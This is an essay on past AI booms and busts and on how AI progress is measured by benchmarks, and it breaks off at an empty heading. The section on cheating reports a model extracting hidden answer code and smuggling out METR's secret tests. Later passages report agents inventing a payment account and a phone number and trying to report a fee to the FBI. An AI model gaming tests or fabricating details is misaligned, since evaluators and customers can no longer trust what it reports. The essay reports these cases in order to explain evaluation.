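In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated Russian into English. Newspapers called it a robot brain. The organisers had picked the 49 sentences it translated beforehand, and the program had a vocabulary of 250 words. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, suggested that machines might be translating in important fields within three to five years. The American government wanted to read Soviet science and paid for a decade of research.

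By 1964 progress was slow enough that the National Research Council set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to investigate. Its members compared machines with human translators and found the machines slower, less accurate and more expensive. In their 1966 report they saw no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation. The government, which had spent about $20 million by then, stopped nearly all funding, although the committee had recommended further research on computational linguistics and on tools to help human translators.

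The committee was right about the machines it examined and roughly right about the next ten years. By 1977 a Canadian program was translating public weather forecasts, which suited it because they use a small vocabulary and repeat the same sentence patterns. Usable translation of ordinary text took decades longer, and came from programs that learned from huge collections of translated documents instead of following rules written by people, as the programs of the 1960s had. No one could have predicted from the committee's cost comparison how well these later programs would work.

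### Perceptrons

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, an early neural network. A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. The perceptron multiplied each input by a weight, added the results and answered yes if the total exceeded a threshold. When it answered wrongly, it changed the weights. After about fifty attempts it could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. Rosenblatt thought perceptrons might eventually make decisions and translate languages.

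In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single layer of such units could not do some very simple things. Suppose a perceptron should answer yes when exactly one of two lights is on. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*:

- With both lights off, the total is 0, and the answer must be no, so *t* is at least 0.
- With one light on, the answer must be yes, so *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*.
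- With both lights on, the answer must be no, so *a* + *b* must not exceed *t*.

But if *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*, their sum is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*. The last condition therefore fails whenever the others hold, so no amount of training can find weights that work.

A second layer of units removes the problem. Researchers knew this in 1969, but they had no good way to train more than one layer. Minsky and Papert's intuition was that research on networks with more layers would be sterile, but they had no proof that those networks would fail too. Money for neural networks was hard to find until the mid-1980s, when backpropagation made it practical to train several layers. Backpropagation is a method of working out how much each weight contributed to an error.

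The pessimism also spread to teaching. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh identified seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. All eight authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford, and three had done their doctorates under Minsky. The most widely used of these books never mentioned neural networks. A rival textbook of 1983 dismissed them in two sentences, saying that earlier attempts had failed. A student who consulted several of these books would have found that they agreed, but much of that agreement came from the same few departments. Minsky and Papert's theorem still holds, but their intuition about additional layers was badly wrong, since today's language models are neural networks with many layers.

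### The Lighthill report and the replies beside it

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council was getting more and more applications for AI grants, and its chairman asked an outsider, the Cambridge applied mathematician James Lighthill, to review the field. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and several replies.

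Lighthill approved of automation with a practical purpose and of computer models of the nervous system, though he found progress in both disappointing. He was much harsher about the work meant to connect the two, which he called "building robots". That work included programs that played games, stacked imaginary blocks or tried to solve problems in general.

Lighthill's main technical argument concerned the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possible sequences as a program searches more steps ahead. With ten options at each step, there are a million possible sequences of six steps and a trillion of twelve, so a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further. Programs limited the search with heuristics, or rules of thumb for where to look, but people had to supply those rules, and Lighthill concluded that the intelligence in such programs was mostly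 the programmer's.

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and that finding good heuristics was the whole point of their work. He thought Lighthill's doubts about large systems were close to an act of faith, since nobody could yet know how far heuristics would go. He also argued that wild forecasts by some researchers were irrelevant to the value of what others had achieved. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, of Edinburgh, defended AI mainly as a way to make theories of the mind precise enough to test. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with Lighthill and thought people might do well to forget the label "artificial intelligence". Donald Michie, also of Edinburgh, objected to Lighthill's categories, which put a parcel-packing robot under automation and a chess program under robots.

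Lighthill refused to speculate beyond the year 2000, so it is fair to judge most of his claims by what had happened by then:

| Claim in 1972 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Machine reading of handwriting "appears completely out of reach" | Wrong. By the late 1990s, banks were using a neural network to read handwritten cheques |
| Poor prospects for commercially valuable translation programs | Too gloomy. The European Commission bought one in 1976, though people had to correct its output |
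| No general system that learns and copes with a large body of knowledge in the 20th century | Right |
| AI will split into specialised fields tied to their applications | Largely right. By the 2000s many researchers called their work machine learning, analytics or informatics |
| Possible all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s, and machines beyond human intelligence by 2000 (enthusiasts who wrote to Lighthill) | Wrong |

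Lighthill was also right to be cautious about SHRDLU, the most admired program of the day. Terry Winograd's program answered questions in English about a table of coloured blocks, and some researchers took it as a sign that the field was about to advance quickly. Lighthill praised it but expected its method to fail in any much larger domain. Winograd later said he had carefully scripted its famous conversation and that the program was never reliable even with blocks.

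British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Lighthill had not recommended specific cuts, and even Sutherland thought British work was about seven years behind the best American laboratories. Sutherland advised against spending a large sum, such as £1 million, straight away, because there were too few good researchers to use it. The loss of confidence therefore partly reflected the state of British AI, which makes it weaker evidence about AI in general.

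### DARPA's cuts and the disputed winter of the 1970s

Most American AI funding came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had let a few leading researchers spend it much as they liked. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required defence research to serve a military mission. By 1974 funding for general AI research was hard to find. The amendment would have caused much of this shortage even if every laboratory had met its targets.

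DARPA's speech recognition project lost its funding even though it came close to its targets. In 1971 the agency set a goal of recognising a limited vocabulary in nearly real time. Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system, which recognised about a thousand words, came closest, mostly because its builders had stored the possible sentences in advance. DARPA had hoped for a system that could respond to a pilot's spoken commands, and it ended support worth about $3 million a year.

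People disagreed about the reason. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, blamed his colleagues, who had promised too much in one proposal and felt they couldn't promise less in the next. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) includes another explanation from Ron Ohlander, who later worked at DARPA. He had heard that the speech project ended because of internal politics, as the agency wanted to pay for newer things. By 2001 the speech recognition market was worth about $4 billion, and several successful products used methods that the Carnegie Mellon team had worked on.

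Haigh argues that the winter of the 1970s never happened. His evidence includes the growth of SIGART, an AI interest group for computer scientists, from 1,241 members when Lighthill's survey came out to 3,500 by mid-1978. He and the historians who describe a winter are partly measuring different things, because the cuts hurt a few large laboratories while many more people elsewhere took up the subject. Membership measures interest, though, and can't show how much useful work the new members did.

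### Expert systems and the boom of the 1980s

By the late 1970s, many researchers had concluded that a program needs a great deal of knowledge about its subject. An expert system stores this knowledge as rules. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviews a specialist, drafts rules and runs the program on test cases. When the program makes a mistake, the engineer traces the chain of rules behind the answer and asks the specialist what to change. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the method's best-known advocate, claimed that a program with a few hundred good rules could match a skilled professional.

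The showpiece was XCON, a system that began with 480 rules and turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into lists of compatible parts. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, although another common account puts the savings at $40 million over six years. Either figure would be impressive, but both cover only one well-understood job at one company.

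By 1985 companies were spending over $1 billion a year on AI, mostly on their own AI departments. Some bought Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers used. Governments also funded AI. In 1981 Japan set aside $850 million for its Fifth Generation project, which was supposed to produce computers that could converse, translate, interpret pictures and reason. Feigenbaum warned Americans that Japan might overtake them in computing as it had in television sets. Britain set up the Alvey programme, and in 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, with a self-driving military vehicle among its goals. DARPA justified it to Congress on the assumption that existing methods would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved.

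### The 1984 panel

The term "AI winter" dates from this boom. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott of Yale opened a panel by describing a worst case. He imagined that within five years Strategic Computing would collapse, Japan would give up, every AI start-up would fail, and researchers would rename their projects because nobody would pay for AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", but he didn't think even a milder version was likely.

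In popular histories of the panel, Roger Schank and a fellow panellist warn of a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press, then funders make severe cuts and serious research ends. The usual source is Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI. The transcript that McDermott and colleagues published contains no such chain. Schank, also of Yale, even called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant".

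Schank was worried that large companies were filling AI groups with people who had read one book on the subject. He thought these groups would produce less than their employers expected, and that the companies' presidents would then complain to top Defense Department officials, who could cut research funding. He feared this would happen even if the technology worked but took longer than planned.

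John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had designed XCON, doubted that disappointed customers would give up. He argued that a customer who had hoped for a flawless system and got a useful one would become better informed, and that people would keep trying as long as some projects succeeded. An audience member then asked for examples of working expert systems from the previous five years. McDermott named several but couldn't say how much money those outside DEC had saved.

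Ohlander said there was no chance of another retreat like the one from speech research. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University expected an "AI dusk", with smaller hopes and better research. A man from a Fortune 50 company said his four-person group knew very little AI and was already trying to stop using the term. Schank wished he could check on the group two years later.

Of the six speakers, only Schank said he thought doomsday was coming. Most were publicly hopeful and funding still fell, so the panel is poor evidence that researchers' gloom starts a winter.

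### How the 1980s boom ended

The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987 because ordinary workstations had become powerful enough to run Lisp programs for less. An industry worth about half a billion dollars disappeared within roughly a year. This was a disaster for the manufacturers, but AI programs had become cheaper to run.

Companies bought expert systems to replace scarce experts, then found that they needed scarce experts to maintain them. In 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its systems, which few other firms could afford. The programs couldn't learn, and unusual inputs could produce absurd answers. Haigh contrasts expert systems with relational databases, which also moved from university and industrial laboratories to start-ups at about this time. Businesses everywhere adopted relational databases, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful companies by selling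 them.

Jack Schwartz, who became head of computing research at DARPA in 1987, dismissed expert systems as clever programming and cut AI funding heavily. General budget cuts under President Reagan also contributed. DARPA ended its self-driving vehicle project at the end of 1987, though related work at Carnegie Mellon helped later researchers. A military planning program from the same initiative was a clear success in the 1991 Gulf War. Japan closed its Fifth Generation project in 1992 without reaching its original goals.

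Most of the unlikely worst case that Drew McDermott described had come true. The pessimists were right that expert systems would not lead to general intelligence, and discussion of expert systems never recovered. But their judgement did not apply to every other kind of AI. Another column in Communications of the ACM describes robots that reacted directly to their surroundings instead of relying on stored expert knowledge. By the early 2000s, a company that the roboticist Rodney Brooks had founded with his students had put millions of robotic vacuum cleaners into homes.

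In 2008 the computer scientist James Hendler offered an explanation that put less weight on hype. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, summarises it as three conditions that came together. American funding cuts in the 1970s took five to ten years to do their damage, because approved projects continued until their money ran out. AI researchers then "disowned" expert systems that worked in industry and turned to problems where they had made less progress. Meanwhile, cheap hardware disrupted researchers' working arrangements.

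The delay Hendler describes is hard to reconcile with the large amounts of money that arrived after 1983. It is more plausible if the cuts had reduced the supply of trained people. In 1984 Schank reported that a DARPA official had complained of having more money than researchers to spend it on. But SIGART had nearly tripled in size during the supposed drought, and high pay in industry could equally have caused the shortage.

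The idea that researchers disowned expert systems has better support. Schank told the panel that when he described his company's educational software as containing no AI at all, his colleague replied, "Oh, sort of like expert systems, huh?" Schank also urged the man from the Fortune 50 company to say that he had smart programmers, not an AI group. Chandrasekaran thought AI might be better off if commercial systems became a separate field. These researchers had good scientific reasons to exclude these systems from AI, but doing so also left fewer successes to set against the failures when funders asked what AI had achieved.

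### The AI effect

People often stop calling a task a test of intelligence once a machine can do it. This habit, known as the AI effect, makes the field's record look worse than it is. Suppose a critic in 1970 lists ten tasks that would require real AI, and by 2010 machines can do six of them. The record is six out of ten. If the critic instead removes each task as soon as a machine can do it, the record is zero out of four in 2010 and zero at every earlier date.

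Lighthill's survey has early examples of achievements that were not credited to AI. He reported that an automatic system could land large aircraft better than human pilots, but he credited conventional engineering and used the system to show how far AI had fallen behind. He also discounted chess programs because their judgement of a position came from human players and the computer only added speed. Wilson names search engines, spam filters and software that reads printed text as other products of language research that may have lost recognition because they succeeded.

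Lowering one's opinion of a task after a machine does it is sometimes fair. Before 1997, many people believed that a machine would need broad intelligence to beat the world chess champion. IBM's Deep Blue did it mainly by searching enormous numbers of moves, and it couldn't do much else. Its win showed that chess requires less general intelligence than people had thought, but it was still an achievement, because no machine had done it before.

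People can also apply the label "AI" more broadly when the field is in fashion. Chandrasekaran complained in 1984 that people had started to think they were doing AI whenever they wrote a program in Lisp. A company that calls ordinary software AI makes the field look more successful than it is, and people later partly blame the field when the software disappoints.

### Testing Gartner's hype cycle

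Commentators often describe these episodes with a curve that the consulting firm Gartner has published since 1995. It plots expectations, or visibility in older versions, against time. The curve starts at an "innovation trigger", climbs steeply to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment", then rises more gently along a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity". Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve and estimate how many years it will take to reach the plateau.

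Menzies (2003), in *21st-Century AI*, wrote that new technologies such as AI typically follow this curve, and cited the soaring attendance at AI conferences in the mid-1980s and the bust that followed. But one boom and bust can't show what is typical. That would require tracking many technologies, including forgotten ones.

In an early study, *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (2010), Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer criticised the theory behind the hype cycle curve, which combines a burst of public excitement with the gradual maturing of a technology. They also found inconsistencies when they followed technologies through Gartner's yearly charts. Ozgur Dedehayir and Steinert re-examined Gartner's records in *The hype cycle model* (2016) and also found mismatches with the model. They suggested that researchers study peaks and disappointments without assuming that every technology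 goes through the whole cycle.

Two less formal checks give a better idea of how often technologies follow the hype cycle. Michael Mullany, an investor, reviewed Gartner's charts of emerging technologies in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Of more than 200 technologies, he found only a handful that Gartner had identified early and that then followed the cycle roughly as drawn. More than 50 appeared on the charts for only one year. The Economist, in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. Both checks involve judgement about what counts as a recovery, but neither supports the idea that a slump is just a stage on the way to success.

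The curve's shape also depends on a choice that Gartner never has to state. Take an invented technology, with excitement measured in news articles a day and maturity on a ten-point scale:

| | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles a day | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Maturity | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Sum | 0 | 11 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Sum, counting articles in tens | 0 | 2 | 3.2 | 6 | 8 |

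The third row has a peak and a trough. The last row rises steadily, although the technology and the press coverage are the same. Without units on the vertical axis, a reader can't tell which version a chart shows, or whether either fits the facts.

Because the curve has no dates, it also can't show whether a technology is heading into a long trough, pausing before a higher peak or disappearing for good after enthusiasm falls. Gartner put generative AI, which includes chatbots and image generators, at the peak in 2023 and in the trough in 2025. These placements reflect its analysts' opinion of the mood and don't measure what the models could do in either year.

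It is also unclear which technology the curve should follow. Expert systems rose and fell without the recovery the curve predicts. Neural networks attracted enthusiasm around 1960, in the late 1980s and again after 2012, with slumps in between. A single curve for "AI" would show a recovery in the 2010s, but that recovery came from neural networks, not expert systems.

### What the winters can predict

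A common argument is that every AI boom has ended in a winter, so this one will too. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how little the past cases can support. If something has happened in *s* out of *n* comparable cases, and every underlying frequency seemed equally likely beforehand, then:

> probability that it happens next time = (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

If two booms both ended in winters, the estimated chance of another winter is 3/4. If Haigh is right that the field came through the 1970s without a winter, only one of the two booms counts, and the estimate falls to 1/2. Counting six separate busts, including machine translation and perceptrons, raises it to 7/8. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how one counts. A list of winters also leaves out any period of enthusiasm that did not end in one, which pushes the estimate up. None of these estimates includes a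 date for the next winter, and no amount of progress can disprove a forecast without a date.

The cases are also hard to compare because AI's sources of funding have changed. In the 1970s and 1980s, a few officials could remove much of a country's AI funding, as Schwarz did at DARPA. In 2026 most of the money comes from large technology companies, their investors and lenders, and paying customers. A critical government review would matter less than it did in 1973, while high interest rates or a fall in share prices would matter more. Private funding might last longer because it comes from more sources, or it might fall faster because investors watch one another.

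The old episodes are more useful for judging particular promises. SHRDLU and the Georgetown translator worked in small domains that their makers had chosen, and neither method coped with ordinary language. XCON did valuable work at DEC, but most other companies couldn't afford the staff to keep such a system running. Those facts were good reasons to predict trouble, but nobody had anywhere near enough evidence to predict that machines would never translate or read handwriting.

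A loss of funding is weak evidence about whether a method can work. Neural networks and expert systems both lost their backers, and only neural networks later became the basis of most of the field. A new winter would probably reduce existing capabilities less than the word suggests. Developers might train fewer models, but existing ones would keep working as long as somebody paid for the computers to run them.

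## How AI progress is measured, and how each measure misleads

James Lighthill had no common scale for comparing programs when he judged the AI of 1972. Researchers now have hundreds of benchmarks and two widely quoted summary measures. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Both measures have risen quickly since 2023, and both can make AI look better or worse than it is.

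### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI uses an equation from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it as:

> expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's ability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The slope α sets how fast scores rise as ability passes difficulty. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

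Two of Epoch's benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, which measure how sharply scores rise as models improve. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. A model whose capability rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The ARC-AGI gain would make a much better headline, although the improvement in capability is the same.

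The equation also explains why a single benchmark is a poor guide to pace. If ability rises by a steady 10 points a year, scores on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI look like this:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability minus difficulty | −20 | −10 | 0 | +10 | +20 |
| Expected score | 1% | 11% | 50% | 89% | 99% |

Someone who followed only this benchmark would see a slow start, two years of rapid gains and then a plateau, though the pace of progress never changed.

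To cover a longer period, Epoch links benchmarks through models that took more than one of them. In an invented example, two tests each have a slope of 0.1. An old model with an ability of 120 scores 50% on the easy test, so that test's difficulty is also 120. A stronger model scores 88% on the easy test, so its ability is 140. It scores 27% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 150. A new model takes only the hard test and scores 73%, so its ability is 160. The old and new models are 40 points apart, although they never took the same test.

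Epoch does this for 41 benchmarks, estimating every ability, difficulty and slope together, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It gives most models a 90% credible interval, a range that has a 90% probability of containing the model's ability if the equation is right. It leaves out models with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% do little to distinguish models. Epoch runs the index, but Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some Google DeepMind researchers helped write the paper.

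The scale's units are arbitrary. Epoch set them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 165 does not mean that a model is 10% more capable than one that scores 150.

### How fast the index has risen

These are some of the models that set a record on release, using Epoch AI's data from September 2026:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
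| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the record rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterward. It used estimates going back to December 2021, and those for the period before 2023 are very uncertain. The September data start in 2023 and separate reasoning models from the rest. Records rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and by 14 among reasoning models.

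Part of the change was a single jump when the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Epoch's trend line for them began almost 5 points above the line for other models, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. Anyone who extrapolated from the gain between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 would have expected 26 points a year, nearly twice the pace that followed. It was also easy to underestimate progress. GPT-5 disappointed many commentators, but it scored within a tenth of a point of the trend line that Epoch later fitted.

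The newest record may be a sign of further acceleration. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. The September trend pointed to about 168 by then, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174, so the new score is at the very top of that range. But Epoch also re-estimates older models' scores as results come in. Lee put Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, while Mantell and Stewart (2026) put it at 166 in *The Epoch Brief* in October. Re-estimation could therefore account for two of the six points above the trend, and one model is too little to establish a new trend.

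A single score also hides differences between subjects. Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 overall but 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The index covers only models that outsiders can test. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public record understates progress because companies have stronger models that they haven't released.

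### METR's time horizon

METR's measure starts with people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so successful times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its quality checks. It then gives a model six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

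> chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and *b* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model should succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is half an hour.

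Two accounts of the same period can therefore sound contradictory even when both are right. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 320 minutes in January. Days later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the second International AI Safety Report that AI agents (models that carry out tasks using tools) could reliably complete some coding tasks of about half an hour. An enthusiast would quote the first figure and a sceptic the second.

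The two hours in a "two-hour horizon" is how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The even chance of success is an average over tasks of that length, and results vary widely between them. GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded at a third of the tasks near that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each project. An employee who already knows the software would often need much less time, perhaps half an hour for a "two-hour task".

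The 50% horizon has grown roughly exponentially:

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (tested March 2026) | at least 16 hours |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, possibly shorter since 2024. In January 2026 METR estimated 89 days for the period since 2024. Most later estimates are about four months, including the one in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In a two-year forecast, a horizon that doubles every 89 days grows almost 300-fold, while one that doubles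 every four months grows 64-fold.

The estimates also move without any change in the models. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes on METR's first set of tasks and 214 minutes on the larger set it adopted in January. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which cut recent models' figures by up to 20%. METR notes that most of the January estimates fell within the margins of error it had already published, but those margins were wide.

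### When a test runs out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer tell them apart. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model this as a loss of information. A question distinguishes best between models when its difficulty is close to their ability, so as models improve, all the useful information comes from a shrinking set of hard questions. These questions are also the most expensive to write, because few people have the expertise.

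METR's test has the same problem. METR (2026) noted in a progress report that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. If a model completes nearly all of them, its 50% point lies beyond the longest tasks, where the fitted curve has little data behind it. METR therefore warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. Adding longer tasks would take a lot of specialist work, since timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours. If several new models in a row had scored "at least 16 hours", those readings would have been just as compatible with rapid growth as with the plateau a pessimist might have seen.

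In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that needed judgement than at coding.

### Cheating and harnesses

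Even within a test's range, the result depends on how the testers treat cheating. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to score it.

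METR's estimate of the 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures lowers the estimate, because the model might have solved the tasks honestly had it tried, while counting them as successes raises it, because the model may have been unable to solve them honestly. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, equivalent to a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. A commentator could quote only the lowest to claim that AI had slipped back since Claude Opus 4.6, or only the highest to claim that it would soon do two months of work unaided. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication.

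The software around a model can matter as much as the model. This software, called the harness, gives the model information and tools and carries out its instructions. On the day OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, confirmed that score in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), but also reported 62.7% with its own standard harness. The higher score came from a harness that used features OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task.

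Both numbers are accurate. The 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with a competitor's model, because every company's model is tested with the same standard harness, while the 99.9% is more relevant to what people can do with Astra and good software. It is a mistake to compare one company's score under its best harness with another's under the standard one, or to treat the difference between scores under the two harnesses as progress over time. A poor harness can also hide an ability. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that an otherwise capable agent may fail a benchmark task because of a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots) or an unresponsive button.

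### Faulty questions and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified, once the most quoted coding benchmark, has both overstated and understated AI progress. Its 500 problems come from real public software projects, and automatic tests decide whether a model's solution works. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark. If no correct solution could pass their tests, a perfect programmer would score 84%, and models stuck just below that level would look as if AI had stopped improving at coding.

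But the audit also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data. This is called contamination, and it raises scores. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's questions, and its developer accidentally included a fifth of the questions and their answers in its training data. If the model has memorised all of those, it scores 20% plus 60% of the remaining 80%, or 68%. If its successor is no more capable but has memorised two-fifths of the test, it scores 76%, and the eight-point gain would look like a year's progress.

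Developers can get a similar result without the actual questions by training on examples that closely resemble them. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes the suspicion that some developers do this for SWE-bench. It also quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the company's results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", with different versions of the model used for different tests. The paper also describes how OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, then used it to advertise its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems, and the public didn't know about the funding until o3 was announced. That arrangement doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, but it left outsiders with no good way to check.

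FrontierMath had faulty questions too. In June 2026, Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The best score on the hardest tier was about 5% in July 2025 and 98% by September 2026. Corrections can't explain most of that gain, but the two scores come from different sets of problems and don't belong on a single trend line. Epoch has also begun to grade other people's benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart report that, of the eight in its October batch, Epoch verified one, found three flawed and had too little information to judge the rest.

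### Clean tasks and messy work

Most benchmark tasks come with complete instructions and have answers that a computer can mark. Real jobs are messier, with missing information, other people and results that are hard to score. In its original study, METR found that models did worse on messier tasks. It also found that they did much worse when people judged whether the work was usable than when automatic tests did. In the November update, models had to design new evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

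The start-up Andon Labs has tested models on the same kind of work in both simulated and real settings. Its Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson introduced in 2025, puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine with $500 to spend. The model orders stock, sets prices and pays a small daily fee. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made more money on average than the one human tester, but every model failed badly in some runs. In one, Claude misread its situation, stopped trading and tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

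Andon Labs and Anthropic then let a newer Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office, with real money and customers. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave in to requests for discounts, told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and lost money. A second phase, with newer models and better tools for tracking stock and customers, went much better. Because the models and the tools changed together, the improvement can't be credited to either alone.

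In the AI Village, run by AI Digest, several agents each have a computer and work together on open-ended goals while the public watches. In the spring of 2025, four of them raised about $2,000 for charity but struggled with routine jobs such as sharing a document. In their survey of such projects, Kapoor and colleagues likewise found that agents could keep long coding projects on track but were unreliable when they had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. The tasks they could manage that way were ten to a hundred times shorter than those they could manage in text.

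Kapoor and colleagues call these tests open-world evaluations. For their own evaluation, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, which meant filling in forms, publishing a privacy policy and passing Apple's review. The agent succeeded, with one avoidable human intervention after it lost track of where it had stored some login details. It also made up a phone number for the review. The project cost about $1,000, of which $25 was spent on building the app and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

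Such a test can reveal an ability before any benchmark does, but one success is weak evidence of reliability. An agent that succeeds only 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If ten groups each try once and only the successful ones publish, readers will greatly overestimate the agent's reliability. When people help the agent, it is also hard to separate what it did from what they did.

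### Why nobody can tell whether the gap is closing

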